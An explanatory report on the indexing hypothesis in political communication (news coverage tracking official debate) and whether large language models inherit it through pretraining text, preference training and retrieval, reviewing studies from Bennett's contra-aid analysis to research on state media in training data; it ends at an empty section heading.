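# Do language models track elite consensus the way news coverage does?

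## What is indexing, and what would it mean for a language model to do it?

In political communication research, indexing is the tendency of news coverage to match the range of views it presents to the range of debate among officials. Critics of a policy appear in the news when officials disagree about it and appear less once officials agree, whether or not anyone has answered the criticism. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn partly from news text, and people now ask them political questions. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that about 13% of the UK's eligible voters may have used a chatbot to help decide how to vote. So it matters whether a model's answers follow official debate as news coverage does.

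In *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* (1990), the political scientist W. Lance Bennett traces the idea of indexing partly to a breakfast with Tom Brokaw, then NBC's evening news anchor. Brokaw spoke proudly of his reporting on El Salvador's 1982 elections. Bennett replied that NBC had been bold at a time when Congress was also arguing about human rights there. After José Napoleón Duarte won the presidency in 1984, both parties in Congress agreed to support him, and NBC and most other outlets nearly stopped covering the country, although much of what had worried them continued. Frustrated, Brokaw asked what the media were supposed to do after Congress fell silent. Bennett took the question as sincere. Brokaw seemed unable to imagine running the story without officials in it.

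### The hypothesis and its limits

Bennett hypothesizes that news professionals "index" the voices and viewpoints in news and editorials to the range of views in mainstream government debate on the topic. A critic from outside government is covered when someone with power is already saying something similar.

Bennett's claim is about the leading news organisations, meaning the national newspapers, wire services, television networks and big news magazines from which other outlets take their cues. He expected small outlets with a mission or a local audience to depart from it. Only officials who might affect the outcome set the range of views that coverage reflects, so a lone extremist in the legislature does not widen it. The hypothesis also concerns voices that the news presents as credible. Outsiders usually get into the news through a protest or an arrest, which puts them in a bad light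 from the start. Bennett meant the hypothesis for everyday coverage of policies and crises more than for elections, when news organisations readily report polls of a kind that they pass over during a fight in Congress. He was also writing about the United States, and Sabry (2017), in *Unamerican Views*, argues from an international comparison that American models of press and state do not apply to the rest of the world.

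Indexing doesn't require censorship. Bennett doubted that dozens of newsrooms had consulted anyone before dropping El Salvador, and thought it more likely that the story had stopped looking like news. In his phrase, journalists "just know" what qualifies, and that knowledge is built into the beat system and the profession's rewards as much as it is held by individual journalists. They tend to defend the practice by appealing to democracy. Voters chose these officials, they argue, so the press should report what the officials say and let the voters judge. An ABC News vice president gave Bennett a version of this defence for an "analysis" segment in which a map of Cuba turned red and sent a red arrow into Nicaragua, which then infected El Salvador. The executive said the segment accurately described the government's analysis.

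Since interviews mostly produce justifications of this sort, Bennett looked for the norm in printed content. He found that opposition on the *New York Times* opinion pages to US aid for Nicaragua's contra rebels rose and fell with opposition in Congress. He argued that it is generally reasonable to give officials a privileged voice, unless official debate excludes a stable majority of the public or there are doubts about whether officials are acting properly.

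### Consensus, controversy and deviance

A few years before Bennett, the media scholar Daniel Hallin had addressed the same subject in *The Uncensored War* (1986), a study of how American media covered Vietnam. He sorted political views into three nested spheres. In the innermost, the sphere of consensus, journalists feel no need to give the other side. PressThink's *Audience Atomization Overcome* (2009), an essay by the press critic Jay Rosen, gives "Lincoln was a great president" as an example. Around it is the sphere of legitimate controversy, which includes elections and legislative fights, and here reporters are supposed to stay neutral and balance the parties. Contra aid was in this sphere as long as the White House and the House of Representatives disagreed over it. The outermost sphere, deviance, contains views that journalists consider unworthy of a hearing and either ignore or condemn.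 Opposition to the Vietnam War began there, and Hallin recalls in Oxford Research Group's *The Media and War* (2018) that coverage in the early years treated it as treasonous.

Indexing is, roughly, a theory of what moves these boundaries. Hallin's account of Vietnam mostly fits it. He says the media followed the change in opinion more than they led it, and that they followed policy-makers who had come to see the war as unwinnable. But he adds that they also followed the public and the American troops in the field, a wider set of cues than Bennett's.

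The same categories apply to a model's answers. A model may state a view as fact, present it alongside competing views, or leave it out and perhaps warn against it. Rosen complains that journalists sort views this way without noticing, and that they take their sense of what "everyone" agrees on from the professional political class in Washington and present it as the whole country's view.

### Five groups and one question

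It is easy to make the same slide from insiders to everyone when writing about models, because "the mainstream view" could belong to any of several groups. These groups differ, for example, on the origin of the virus behind COVID-19. In July 2026 the White House argued that a laboratory-related incident remained the most likely origin (Khollam, 2026, *White House reignites COVID-19 lab leak debate with explosive claims against Fauci*). Many virologists favour a spillover from animals, and investigations have centred on the animals on sale at a market in Wuhan, according to *Animal spillover?* (Carlson, 2026), an article for the American public broadcaster NPR. The article is also an example of prestige press coverage. Its headline puts the two origins side by side, each with a question mark, and the text then turns to the science. Rasmussen Reports' *Many Suspect COVID-19 Outbreak Was Not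 Accidental* (2026) describes a suspicion among the public that goes well beyond what the White House alleged.

A model's developer is a fifth group. It may have no position on the virus, but it has one on what a good answer looks like. AINews' *Anthropic Releases New Evaluation Showing Claude’s Political Even-Handedness* says that the aims Anthropic has set for its models, which include Claude, include avoiding unsolicited political opinions and representing several perspectives where consensus is lacking. How a model should apply the second aim depends on whose consensus counts. If it is the virologists', the model might reasonably lead with one explanation and mention the other. If it is the officials', the model should give the laboratory hypothesis at least equal prominence, and the balance could shift with the next administration.

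The elites are officials, credentialed experts and the prestige press, and they have a consensus on a position when no influential group among them openly opposes it. There is no elite consensus on the origin of COVID-19. Even officials disagree with each other, and the same White House release accused senior public health officials of having shaped the public narrative. Expert consensus is broad agreement among qualified researchers, which can exist whether or not politicians agree, and can be absent even when they do.

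### Where a view can enter a model's answer

Views can get into an answer during pretraining, during preference training, or through retrieval while the model is responding.

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". The model's first predictions are close to random. Training adjusts its internal numbers slightly, over millions of sentences, until it predicts "right" or "around" as likely endings. The model learns political sentences the same way. It would learn one set of endings for "Opponents of the war are ___" from the newspapers of 1965 and a rather different set from those of 1972, without anyone having chosen a side.

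Bennett's hypothesis was about leading news organisations, but a model trained on the open web also learns from many other sources. OpenAI does not intentionally collect paywalled text, so its training data probably lacks much of the prestige press, except where publishers have agreed to provide it, while public forums and blogs are freely available. *State media control influences large language models* (2026) also found some news scripted or curated by the Chinese government in training datasets.

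Preference training comes afterwards. The model produces several answers to the same prompt, and human reviewers rate them for qualities such as helpfulness, safety and accuracy, as Anthropic explains in its notice on model training. The ratings are then used to steer the model towards answers like those the reviewers preferred. A reviewer who rates an answer as more accurate because it cites a health agency, or as more balanced because it quotes both parties, passes on a judgement about whose views count. This stage also uses the developer's written intentions. Anthropic trains Claude on a constitution, and *Claude's Constitution* says that its content directly shapes Claude's behaviour, though the behaviour might not always live up to it. It is unclear how much this later training changes a model's answers to political questions. Ceron and colleagues studied openly documented models and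 found that, in most of them, political stances in the data were already linked to those in the answers after pretraining, and that the link persisted.

In retrieval, software fetches documents, often by web search, and adds them to the model's input as it composes its answer. A White House statement from the morning can appear in an answer that afternoon, whereas pretraining can include it only when the developer next trains a model. Search results depend on what is on the web, and governments publish heavily there. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) assembles 118 million state media articles in 114 languages.

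### What "tracking" could mean

Suppose that officials divide seventy to thirty in favour of arming a rebel group abroad. A model might "track" them by matching their slant, so that its answers favour arming the rebels to about the same degree. It might instead match their range, presenting as legitimate the positions that some official holds (send weapons, send only food, send nothing) and leaving out the option of helping the government that the rebels are fighting, because no official has proposed it. Or it might change as their views change, so that if the thirty gave up their opposition, the case against arming the rebels would shrink in its answers too.

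A model can be politically biased without indexing. Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every training dataset they examined, and a model that absorbed such a lean would sound like the officials of one party whichever party was in power. Bennett made the same distinction for reporters. He was willing to grant that many of them were liberal, but argued that their liberalism appeared in their coverage only when liberals in government were saying similar things, as when the national media turned against the Vietnam War after more liberals began attacking it. A match between the range of views a model presents and the range among officials is also weak evidence of indexing on its own, because both may present a single answer to a question when the evidence has ruled out the others.

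Answers that move with official debate are closer to indexing, but the two can move together for other reasons. Zaller and Chiu (1999), in *Government's Little Helper*, raised this problem about Bennett's finding. Perhaps Congress was following the press, or some outside factor was influencing both. Or perhaps reporters and legislators shared a culture and reacted alike without taking cues from each other. Reporters didn't need a cue from Congress, for example, to be outraged when the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. With models, the obvious confounder is evidence. If a new study persuades the health agencies and also appears in the model's search results, the model may be following the study. A model indexes in the full sense only if its answers change when official debate changes while the evidence, expert opinion and public opinion stay the same. El Salvador was a telling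 case for Bennett because, by his account, debate in Congress changed after Duarte's election while many features of the situation there did not.

Language models raise two complications that Bennett did not face. Without retrieval, a model cannot follow changes in elite debate between versions, so any shift in its answers has to appear across versions or come from the documents it retrieves. Bennett also studied coverage that followed debate in Washington, whereas a model answers people in many countries and draws on text in many languages, so anyone claiming that it indexes has to specify which government's debate it follows.

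The causes of indexing must also differ between reporters and models. Reporters rely on officials because of the demands of their job. Zaller and Chiu quote the political scientist Leon Sigal's remark that for the reporter "most news is not what has happened, but what someone says has happened". They also quote David Halberstam's description of Washington correspondents who had no foreign policy expertise and relied on what an official told them at a briefing or over lunch. Officials supply a steady flow of well-made material to reporters, who have space to fill every day. A model has no deadline, no beat, and no sources who might stop talking to it. It also cannot move on to another story, as NBC did with El Salvador, because the user has already asked the question.

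If a model's answers resemble indexed news, the resemblance must come from text that journalists had already indexed to elite debate, from the model's reviewers and developer, or from the pages a search returns. A resemblance that came from the text would probably be only approximate. When the networks left El Salvador, they stopped adding reports from there, so a model has less of their reporting to learn from. But as Bennett noted, journalists in the small-audience press kept covering the country, and a crawler can collect whatever work of theirs is online along with everyone else's.

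## How strong is the evidence that news coverage follows official debate?

Language models can inherit indexing from news text only to the extent that journalists practise it. The evidence that journalists do is good for American coverage of foreign policy during the Cold War, and patchier for later years and other countries. Most of it is correlational, so the claim that reporters follow officials, rather than the reverse, still depends partly on accounts from people who have watched reporters at work.

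### The vote on contra aid

Bennett tested the hypothesis on *New York Times* coverage of Nicaragua between January 1983 and mid-October 1986. For most of that time, the Reagan administration was seeking military aid for the contras, and a coalition in the House of Representatives kept refusing it. Two coders read the newspaper's index abstracts for 1,860 news articles and 288 editorials and opinion pieces. Whenever an abstract contained an opinion on contra policy, they noted who held it and whether it was favourable, unfavourable or divided. They found 1,177 opinions and seldom disagreed about how to code them. Bennett kept the coding scheme simple by giving a statement by President Reagan the same weight as one by a grassroots group.

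Of the 889 opinions in news stories, 604 came from the US government. Only 139 came from Americans outside it, and many of those were from candidates in the 1984 presidential primaries. The *Times* referred to opinion polls just 30 times, although Harris polls put public opposition to the policy at almost 60% on average. Half of those references were in the first year, and most of these were to a single poll showing that many Americans did not know which side their government was backing in Central America. Over the next two years, the public became less confused, but the *Times* covered public opinion less.

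A reporter covering a fight in Congress is bound to quote members of Congress, so these counts are only weak evidence of indexing. If the hypothesis is right, opposition on the opinion pages should also rise and fall with official opposition. To test this, Bennett divided the period into 17 intervals, most of which ended with a vote or other action in Congress. For each interval, he calculated official opposition as a share of all the opinions in the paper (180 of the 197 official opponents were in Congress) and compared it with opposition on the opinion pages. The correlation (where 1 is a perfect positive correlation) was .63 when he measured opinion-page opposition as opposing pieces minus supporting ones, and .76 when he measured it as opposing pieces as a share of all opinions.

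The second figure may overstate the support for the hypothesis. Both shares have the same denominator, so a burst of White House statements would shrink both even if Congress and the columnists had not changed their minds. The sample is also small, at seventeen intervals, and Bennett warned against relying too heavily on the statistics.

His stronger evidence is from 1986. Until then, Congress and the *Times* might both have been responding to the same good arguments, so the correlation alone didn't show a problem. That spring, after the House had rejected another request for military aid, the White House and its allies targeted vulnerable members up for re-election. Presidential speeches and paid advertising in their districts accused opponents of contra aid of being soft on communism. In late June the House reversed itself and approved the $100 million package. The Speaker said the campaign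 was key to breaking the coalition against aid.

Official opposition weakened for reasons that, on Bennett's account, had little to do with the policy's merits, while polls still showed that most of the public opposed it. Opposition on the *Times* opinion pages then fell to the bottom of its earlier range, below its level in months when Congress was not dealing with Nicaragua. A newspaper guided by the policy's merits or by public opinion should have kept up its opposition. The *Times* was a hard case for the hypothesis because it had a liberal reputation and three of its regular columnists kept attacking the policy. The fall came from the paper's own editorials and the pieces it invited.

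A problem with this test is that Bennett measured congressional opposition from the *Times* itself. Opponents in Congress supplied 19% of the opinions in the paper in one interval and 5% in the next, which ended with the House vote. But the House approved the aid by only 221 votes to 209, so nearly half its members were still opposed. This makes it hard to say how much of the drop came from a change in Congress and how much from a change in the coverage. The paper may have been responding less to the number of opponents than to which side looked likely to win.

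### Measuring Congress without the newspaper

Zaller and Chiu tried to fix this by measuring congressional opinion directly. They were able to use 35 foreign policy crises from a textbook list that ran from the Soviet takeover of Poland at the end of the Second World War to the Gulf War of 1991. They used roll-call votes for 11 of the crises and speeches on the floor of the House or Senate for 22. Congress had said nothing about the other two, and they counted its silence as support for the administration.

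For the coverage, three students each rated about 25 paragraphs per crisis from *Time* and *Newsweek*. They had to decide whether a paragraph would make an ordinary middle-of-the-road American more hawkish (readier to use military force or aid) or more dovish. One hawkish example described US Marines entering the capital of the Dominican Republic, where a woman muttered that she wished the Americans would take over. A dovish one, from the week Fidel Castro took power in Cuba, described the bodies that the old dictatorship's police had dumped on street corners. Each crisis then received a score:

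(hawkish paragraphs − dovish paragraphs) ÷ all rated paragraphs

Fifteen hawkish, five dovish and five neutral paragraphs would give a score of 0.4. Zaller and Chiu converted these scores to a scale from 0 (all dovish) to 1 (all hawkish), so 0.4 becomes 0.7.

The correlation between the magazines and Congress was .63, which happens to match Bennett's lower figure. It rose to about .70 in the crises with the best data on Congress, after a correction for imperfect coding. This is a much better test than Bennett's, because none of the data on Congress came from news coverage.

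Official debate also left much of the variation in coverage unexplained. All else equal, a military setback, a crisis that had dragged on, and the use of force by the United States against a weak opponent each lowered the hawkishness score of coverage by about .16. Congress was wholly behind the president at the time of the Gulf of Tonkin incident in 1964, but only 16% of congressional speeches were hawkish at the time of the Tet offensive in 1968. According to the model, that change in Congress should have made coverage about 1.2 standard deviations less hawkish, and the differences in military circumstances should have lowered it by another 1.75. Some of the change in Vietnam coverage that appears to follow Congress was therefore probably a response to the war itself.

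Zaller and Chiu also tried to check whether Congress was following the press. If legislators were echoing the press to stay safe at the next election, coverage should be linked more closely to votes than to speeches, because even cautious members have to vote, while speeches tend to come from members with strong convictions. The link was slightly stronger for speeches, but chance could easily have produced the difference. They also looked at senators separately, because other research had found that senators often said what they thought regardless of the electoral risk. The correlation for senators was .68, a little higher than for Congress as a whole. Zaller and Chiu call neither test definitive, and with only 11 crises measured by votes, the tests could have detected only a large effect.

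They used a similar test to check whether reporters and politicians simply shared a culture. They looked at crises in which American culture gave no obvious cue, such as President Truman's firing of General MacArthur and the question of intervening in Angola. The relationship between coverage and official debate was almost the same as in the full set. This is some evidence against the shared-culture explanation, although they chose the crises themselves.

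### After the Cold War

The link between congressional opinion and magazine coverage nearly disappeared in the seven crises from the 1990s that Zaller and Chiu added. In the original crises, as rated by the one coder who worked on both sets, a shift from a wholly dovish to a wholly hawkish Congress was associated with a rise of about .73 in the magazines' score, compared with .14 in the new crises.

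Zaller and Chiu mostly interpret this as journalists becoming more independent, but their data also support a narrower explanation. The relationship had always been weak when the adversary was not communist, and after 1991 none of the adversaries was. Across all years, the slope was .79 for communist adversaries and .17 for the rest. Fear of being on the wrong side of the Cold War may have kept reporters close to official views, as Zaller and Chiu suspect.

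Haiti in 1994 is the clearest exception to indexing in their data. In Congress, 81% of speeches opposed military action, yet the magazines moderately favoured it. When US troops went to Somalia in 1992, the magazines turned sceptical and relied on aid workers and diplomats, many of them not American, who asked what would happen after the food arrived. Somalia is less clear-cut, though. The political scientist Jonathan Mermin found that various government officials had orchestrated the months of famine coverage that preceded the intervention, which weakens the case that the press pushed the government into acting.

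Zaller and Chiu suggest that "indexing" may cover several habits. In source indexing, reporters summarise whatever the people they talk to tell them. In power indexing, they favour information that helps to predict what will happen, and so pay most attention to those who can decide the outcome. In political indexing, which Zaller and Chiu think was typical of the Cold War, fear or uncertainty leads reporters to tell the story that political authorities want told. Power indexing would explain why the *Times* paid less attention to 209 members of the House who were about to lose.

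### Copying the shares or staying within the bounds

Indexing is also ambiguous about whether coverage matches the shares of views in official debate (the proportional reading) or only stays within the range of those views (the parametric reading). If 10% of official statements oppose an air strike, the proportional reading predicts that roughly a tenth of the opinions in the news will oppose it too. On the parametric reading, opponents could get half the space or hardly any. Both readings predict the same coverage when officials are unanimous, so researchers can only test one against the other when officials disagree.

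Althaus, Edy and colleagues (1996), in *Revising the Indexing Hypothesis*, drew this distinction and applied it to *New York Times* coverage of the 1985–86 crisis between the United States and Libya. They concluded that indexing was valuable but needed refining. The *Times* gave some American elites more prominence than a proportional match would, and others less. According to Zaller and Chiu's summary of the research, it neglected options that members of Congress favoured but the administration did not take seriously. It gave a lot of attention to the War Powers Act, through which Congress might have constrained the president. Journalists also went to foreign sources for opinions against the dominant policy, which is hard to explain even on the parametric reading if "officials" means American officials.

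More recent evidence against proportional indexing comes from domestic news. In *On the Congress Beat*, Curry, Lee and Oldham (2024) studied coverage of the response to COVID-19 because the two parties in Congress had agreed on it quickly and almost completely. The coverage still emphasised conflict. They attribute much of this to the beat system. Congress acts faster when it agrees, so a reporter with a steady quota of stories about Congress will write most of them about disagreements. If members pass one bill in a week and argue over another for two months, a reporter who files every day will write about eight times as many stories about the argument, even if both bills pass unanimously. This would also explain why the imbalance was greater in national newspapers, which cover Congress steadily, than on television, which often covers it only when a law passes.

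This finding is compatible with Bennett's theory, because the people arguing in those stories were mostly members of Congress. It gives no evidence that the news covered outside critics whose views officials had not already discussed. But it means the share of conflict in the news can't be used to measure how divided officials are.

### Foreign critics and the Iraq war

Bennett's hypothesis explains coverage less well when the critics are not American officials. Althaus (2003), in *When News Norms Collide, Follow the Lead*, studied evening television news during the Persian Gulf crisis of 1990 and 1991. Far more of the criticism of US involvement came from sources outside American government institutions than from the debate among domestic political leaders. The amount of criticism in the news generally did not rise and fall with criticism from officials.

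The months before the 2003 invasion of Iraq are often cited as the textbook example of the press following the government. In *Whose Views Made the News?* (2010), Danny Hayes and Matt Guardino analysed all 1,434 stories about Iraq on the ABC, CBS and NBC evening news from August 2002 until the day before the main attack. Much of what they found fits that description. Bush administration officials were the most frequently quoted sources, anti-war groups and Democrats who opposed the war were rarely heard, and the coverage overall favoured war.

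The Democrats' silence was partly their own doing. In *Influence from Abroad*, Hayes and Guardino point out that a majority of Democratic senators had voted in October 2002 to authorise force, and that the party never mounted a loud or consistent campaign against the invasion. Some politicians, such as Senator Robert Byrd, opposed it, but they had no organised bloc like the one that had resisted contra aid. Yet a CBS News poll from late February 2003, cited in *Misperceptions, the Media, and the Iraq War*, found that 64% of Americans wanted to wait for United Nations approval. As with the contras, Americans who disagreed with their leaders had a hard time finding other Americans on the news who spoke for them.

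An earlier analysis by Hayes and Guardino, covering ABC and CBS, classed 34% of source quotations as supportive of the war, 35% as neutral and 30% as opposed. Nearly all of the opposed quotations came from abroad, according to CBS News' *Selling The War, Part CCXVI*. Hayes and Guardino argue that reporters wanted balance and conflict, found little of either in Washington, and looked for them overseas. Reporters also pay attention to anyone who can affect whether a war happens, as France could through the UN Security Council.

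How much this damages the theory depends on whether foreign critics count as credible voices. Mermin left them out of most of his analyses of eight US military actions because he thought they seldom address American concerns. Hayes and Guardino think that was a mistake. More than 90% of Republicans supported the invasion, while support among Democrats fell below half in many polls, even though Democratic leaders had given their voters few arguments against it. Hayes and Guardino attribute that gap largely to critics in Europe and at the UN, whose arguments reached attentive Democrats through the news. Many Democrats presumably already distrusted President Bush, so the polls alone cannot show how much foreign critics contributed to the gap.

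The 30% figure probably overstates how much credible dissent there was. Some of the foreign opposition came from the Iraqi government, whose denials were unlikely to make American viewers see opposing the war as respectable. Still, the presence of foreign critics rules out the simplest version of indexing, in which opposition disappears from the news once Washington agrees. A narrower version fits Iraq well, since domestic critics got little coverage without domestic officials behind them, and most of the critics who appeared instead were officials of other governments.

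### Frames and unplanned events

The political scientist Robert Entman tried to account for this sort of variation in his cascade model, published in 2003 and expanded in *Projections of Power* (2004). The model describes how frames spread. A frame is an interpretation that defines a problem, names its cause, passes moral judgement and recommends a remedy. For example, calling the attacks of 11 September 2001 an act of war by evil people is a frame that implies a remedy. In the model, frames pass from the White House to other officials and experts, then to news organisations, and finally to the public. People at each level can alter the frame they receive or send a rival one back up, though that takes more effort. The White House is most successful at spreading its frame when the frame fits what people already believe. When events are ambiguous or the culture supports conflicting interpretations,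 other elites and journalists have more room to challenge it.

The cascade model describes the press more realistically than a strict reading of indexing, because it gives journalists some power of their own. It is also harder to test, because if influence can run in both directions at every level, almost any pattern of coverage fits the model after the fact. Bennett's version of indexing at least predicts how opinion pages should change when Congress changes its position.

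Unplanned events can also take news out of officials' control. A bombing or a leaked photograph can become a story before officials have decided what to say, and cheaper cameras and satellite links made such stories easier to broadcast. In a 2003 study of international news on CNN, Steven Livingston and Bennett found that event-driven stories had become much more common, but officials remained about as prominent in them as in other news. The event may determine what the story is about while officials still supply much of the interpretation. Althaus, Edy and colleagues concluded from the Libya crisis that a focus on events could either support indexing or counteract it.

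### Other countries

Most of this research is American. Cristina Archetti's *Unamerican Views* (2008) compared how two leading newspapers in each of four countries covered the 11 September attacks and the two months that followed. Archetti broke front-page stories, editorials and government statements down into simple ideas, such as "the attack was an act of war" or "the terrorists hate America", and then compared the most frequent ones.

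In the United States, the newspapers' front pages had fewer common ideas than the government's statements (24 against 34), and about two-thirds of those on the front page of the *New York Times* also appeared in the statements. In France, *Le Monde* had 57 common ideas, against the government's 31, and only 30% of the newspaper's ideas were also among the government's. Front-page coverage in Italy and Pakistan was also wider than the government's account. Archetti attributes the differences to national interest, each newspaper's editorial policy and journalistic culture. Italian papers, for example, see offering readers a selection of opinions as part of their job, and the *Corriere della Sera* ran contributions from academics almost every day.

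Archetti stresses that the result can change with the measure. The *New York Times* reproduced 47% of its government's common ideas, while *Le Monde* reproduced 55% and Pakistan's *Dawn* 65%. By that measure the foreign papers followed their governments more closely, and they look independent only because they also printed so many other ideas. Archetti complains that almost every study since Bennett's has defined a match differently. That may partly explain why Bennett and Jarol Manheim found in 1993 that *New York Times* coverage of the Gulf War tracked official debate, while Althaus found that television coverage of the same crisis did not.

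Archetti's study is good evidence that the press in some countries presents a wider range of ideas than the government does. It cannot show whether that range widens and narrows with official debate, because it combines two months of coverage of a single crisis, and the only official statements it includes are those of national leaders and their foreign and defence ministers.

Coverage can also include a wide range of ideas and still favour the government. *Coverage of Taliban's takeover of Afghanistan in the international press* examined how newspapers in seven countries, including the United States, India, Russia and Iran, reported the 2021 takeover. In democracies and authoritarian states alike, the press mainly supported its own government's policy towards the Taliban. Newspapers in democracies did print some criticism, but it was tactical. Going by this study, indexing may apply more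 widely than Archetti suggests, at least when national security is at stake, although this study too covers only one crisis.

### What a better test would need

A better test would start with a record of elite debate that did not come from the press. Such records are improving. *Voice of the Congress and of the People on Foreign Relations, 1945-2022* draws on more than 60,000 statements by legislators, including thousands from archives. A researcher could use this kind of material to count how many members of Congress were still speaking against contra aid in June 1986, and compare that number with how many the *Times* quoted.

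A stronger test would also need a moment when official debate changed and little else did. Zaller and Chiu considered measuring coverage just before and just after Congress took a position, but abandoned the idea. Some crises, like the start of the Korean War, moved too fast. In others, like the fall of Saigon, opinion had been stable for so long that neither Congress nor the press could sensibly be said to have moved first. The contra vote is still valuable, despite the flaw in its measure of Congress, because election-year pressure gave legislators a motive to change position that editorial writers did not share.

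The order of events does not show who influenced whom. Sheshadri and colleagues (2018) report in *The Causal Link between News Framing and Legislation* that news coverage is a "Granger causal" precursor of federal legislation, meaning that past coverage improves predictions of legislation. They take this as evidence that the news independently influences legislation. But newspapers write about bills long before the bills pass, so coverage would come first even if reporters were only following Congress.

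A stronger approach is to study a change in news coverage that wasn't a response to what politicians were doing. Fox News became available in stages in the late 1990s, and PoliSciData's *New Study Reveals How Fox News Influenced Congressional Voting Near Elections* describes how researchers used this gradual spread to study the channel's effect on members of Congress. They found that it influenced votes as elections approached. The House vote in the contra case came less than five months before an election, which is a reason to take seriously the possibility that news coverage influenced that vote too.

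Even a study that handled all of this could go wrong in its choice of cases. Presidents can influence which events become crises, and they may avoid crises in which they expect to lose the support of the press and Congress. When North Korea seized the USS *Pueblo* and its crew in 1968, President Johnson played the incident down, perhaps because he doubted that he could win the support of either for another crisis during the Vietnam War. The incident did not make the textbook's list of major events, so it is missing from Zaller and Chiu's data.

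## Does training text carry the views of powerful institutions into models?

If journalists match the range of views in their coverage to the range in official debate, that coverage first reaches a language model in pretraining, along with government pages, company websites and forum posts. There is good evidence that government-scripted news can make a model's answers more favourable to that government. The evidence is much weaker for a free press, whose journalists may stay within the same range of views but don't share a script.

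### Why frequency and phrasing matter

In pretraining, the model gives a probability to every possible next word, and the training software penalises it according to the probability it gave the word that actually came next. The penalty is usually the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is close to zero when the probability is near one and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

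Suppose that "The contras are" appears 100 times in the training text, followed by "heroes" 70 times and "terrorists" 30 times. If the model gives "heroes" a probability of p and "terrorists" the remainder, its total penalty is

−70 log p − 30 log(1 − p)

The average penalty per sentence is lowest when p is 0.7, at about 0.61 (using natural logarithms). Even odds would give a penalty of 0.69. A model that gave "heroes” a 99% probability would average 1.39, because of the 30 sentences that ended the other way. Training therefore moves the model towards the frequencies in its text, regardless of the merits of the contras.

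Few sentences recur 100 times in practice. But the model uses the same parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) for all text, so what it learns from one sentence carries over to similar ones. It also learns from context who tends to say what, so "The White House called the contras ___" and "Nicaragua's government called the contras ___" can have different likely endings. The language of a question is also part of the context, so a model asked a question in Chinese tends to draw more on Chinese text.

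A model's answers can further underrepresent minority views. If the text is split 70–30 between "heroes" and "terrorists", software that always chooses the likeliest word will produce "heroes" every time. If it instead chooses at random according to the probabilities, about 30% of users will see "terrorists", but a user who asks only once will see just one of the two words. Preference training, which follows the initial training on text, changes these probabilities and can teach a model to describe both views.

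Institutions have several advantages under this procedure. One is volume, since a ministry with a press office publishes every working day, and every page adds sentences that end the ministry's way. Repetition also helps, because models memorise some of the text they see often. *State media control influences large language models*, which Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and colleagues published in *Nature* in May 2026, cites an estimate that a model with six billion parameters had memorised about 1% of its training data. Larger models memorise more. Developers usually remove duplicate pages, but a passage that appears on a thousand otherwise different pages can remain in the training data.

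Repetition in training text has more effect on a model when the wording is consistent. If ten newspapers print the same official sentence about a policy, every copy raises the probability that the model will produce that sentence. Ten critics who object to the policy in different words each slightly raise the probability of a different sentence. Models do connect paraphrases, so the objections still have some combined effect, but they have less effect on any particular phrase.

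Official prose may also have more influence on models because of its style. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, studied how models learn from texts that contradict each other. The models learned faster from formal, correctly spelled text and favoured its claims, and this tendency was more evident in larger models. Li and colleagues traced it to features that mark a text as consistent with the majority of the data. They could create or erase preferences by changing which features appeared in text that agreed with the majority. If so, a press release gains influence in pretraining by resembling other texts that mostly agree with each other, rather than through any built-in authority, and a well-written hoax could gain influence in the same way.

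State-owned media also often have no paywall. Waight and colleagues point out that these outlets have escaped the financial pressures that weakened the press in many democracies, which may be the reason.

### What the collections contain

Commercial developers keep what is in their training data secret, so researchers study open collections. Many of these come from Common Crawl, an archive that by February 2024 held more than 250 billion web pages spanning 17 years. Waight and colleagues examined the nearly 190 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a cleaned-up version of the archive.

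About 7.6% of those documents came from a known Chinese government or news site. Government and court sites alone supplied 1.65%, and Chinese-language Wikipedia supplied 0.04%. Most of the collection had little to do with politics or journalism. Its most common source was a site with news and products for the IT industry, and the next was a site for hairstyling services. These counts are based on web addresses, so they miss official sites that weren't on the researchers' list and Wikipedia text that remained after cleaning only as a copy on another site.

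Wikipedia's share is much larger in collections that developers assemble from chosen sources. In the Pile, a widely used and mostly English collection, it has a weight of about 1.5%, slightly less than the out-of-copyright books of Project Gutenberg. This figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier one, which counts documents rather than weighting text, but the two show how much Wikipedia's share depends on the developer's choices.

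For English, Ceron and colleagues sampled four pretraining collections and found that an average of about 5.4% of documents leaned left or right, with between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. A count like this could easily miss indexing. A news report that quotes a senator from each party and nobody else would probably count as neutral, even though Bennett's hypothesis is about that choice of sources.

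How much a document influences a model also depends on when it appears in training, and later text probably has more influence. The developers of OLMo 3, one of the models that Ceron and colleagues studied, used 90% of their pretraining computation on a broad web collection and the last 10% on a smaller, filtered collection of higher quality. A source with a tiny share of the web could therefore matter a good deal if it is common in the smaller collection.

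### Wikipedia's rules and blocked crawlers

Wikipedia reflects choices that other publishers have already made. Under its rules, editors should use reliable published sources and leave out their own research. Articles should also cover each significant view in proportion to its prominence in those sources, a rule called due weight. This resembles proportional indexing, except that coverage follows published sources instead of official debate.

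If the sources are indexed, the article will be too. An editor who summarised the *New York Times* news stories from Bennett's contra study in strict proportion would give about 68% of the space to the US government's opinions. The article would leave out any critic whom no reliable source had quoted, however good the criticism was.

But Wikipedia's rules also favour scholarship where it exists. An article about the contra war can now draw on decades of work by historians, who could quote critics of the war whether or not members of Congress opposed it. Wikipedia is therefore likely to follow the press most closely on recent events, and to move towards expert opinion as scholars publish research on them. A model trained on both kinds of article may reflect the press on some topics and experts on others.

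Publishers can change the mix of training text by keeping crawlers out. They can list pages that crawlers should skip in a file called robots.txt, although compliance is voluntary. They can also put up paywalls or sue AI companies for using their work, as the *New York Times* has done. None of these steps automatically removes pages already in an archive, so they mostly affect what models can learn about recent events.

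Suppose a collection has 100 pages about a bill: 20 from a ministry, 40 from newspapers, and 40 from blogs and forums. If the newspapers block access to 30 of their pages, the ministry's share rises from 20% to 29%, and the share from blogs and forums rises from 40% to 57%. Blocking makes official text more prominent relative to the press, but it also gives more weight to people the press would never have quoted. Whether the range of views narrows or widens depends on what those people write.

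### From Chinese newspapers to training data

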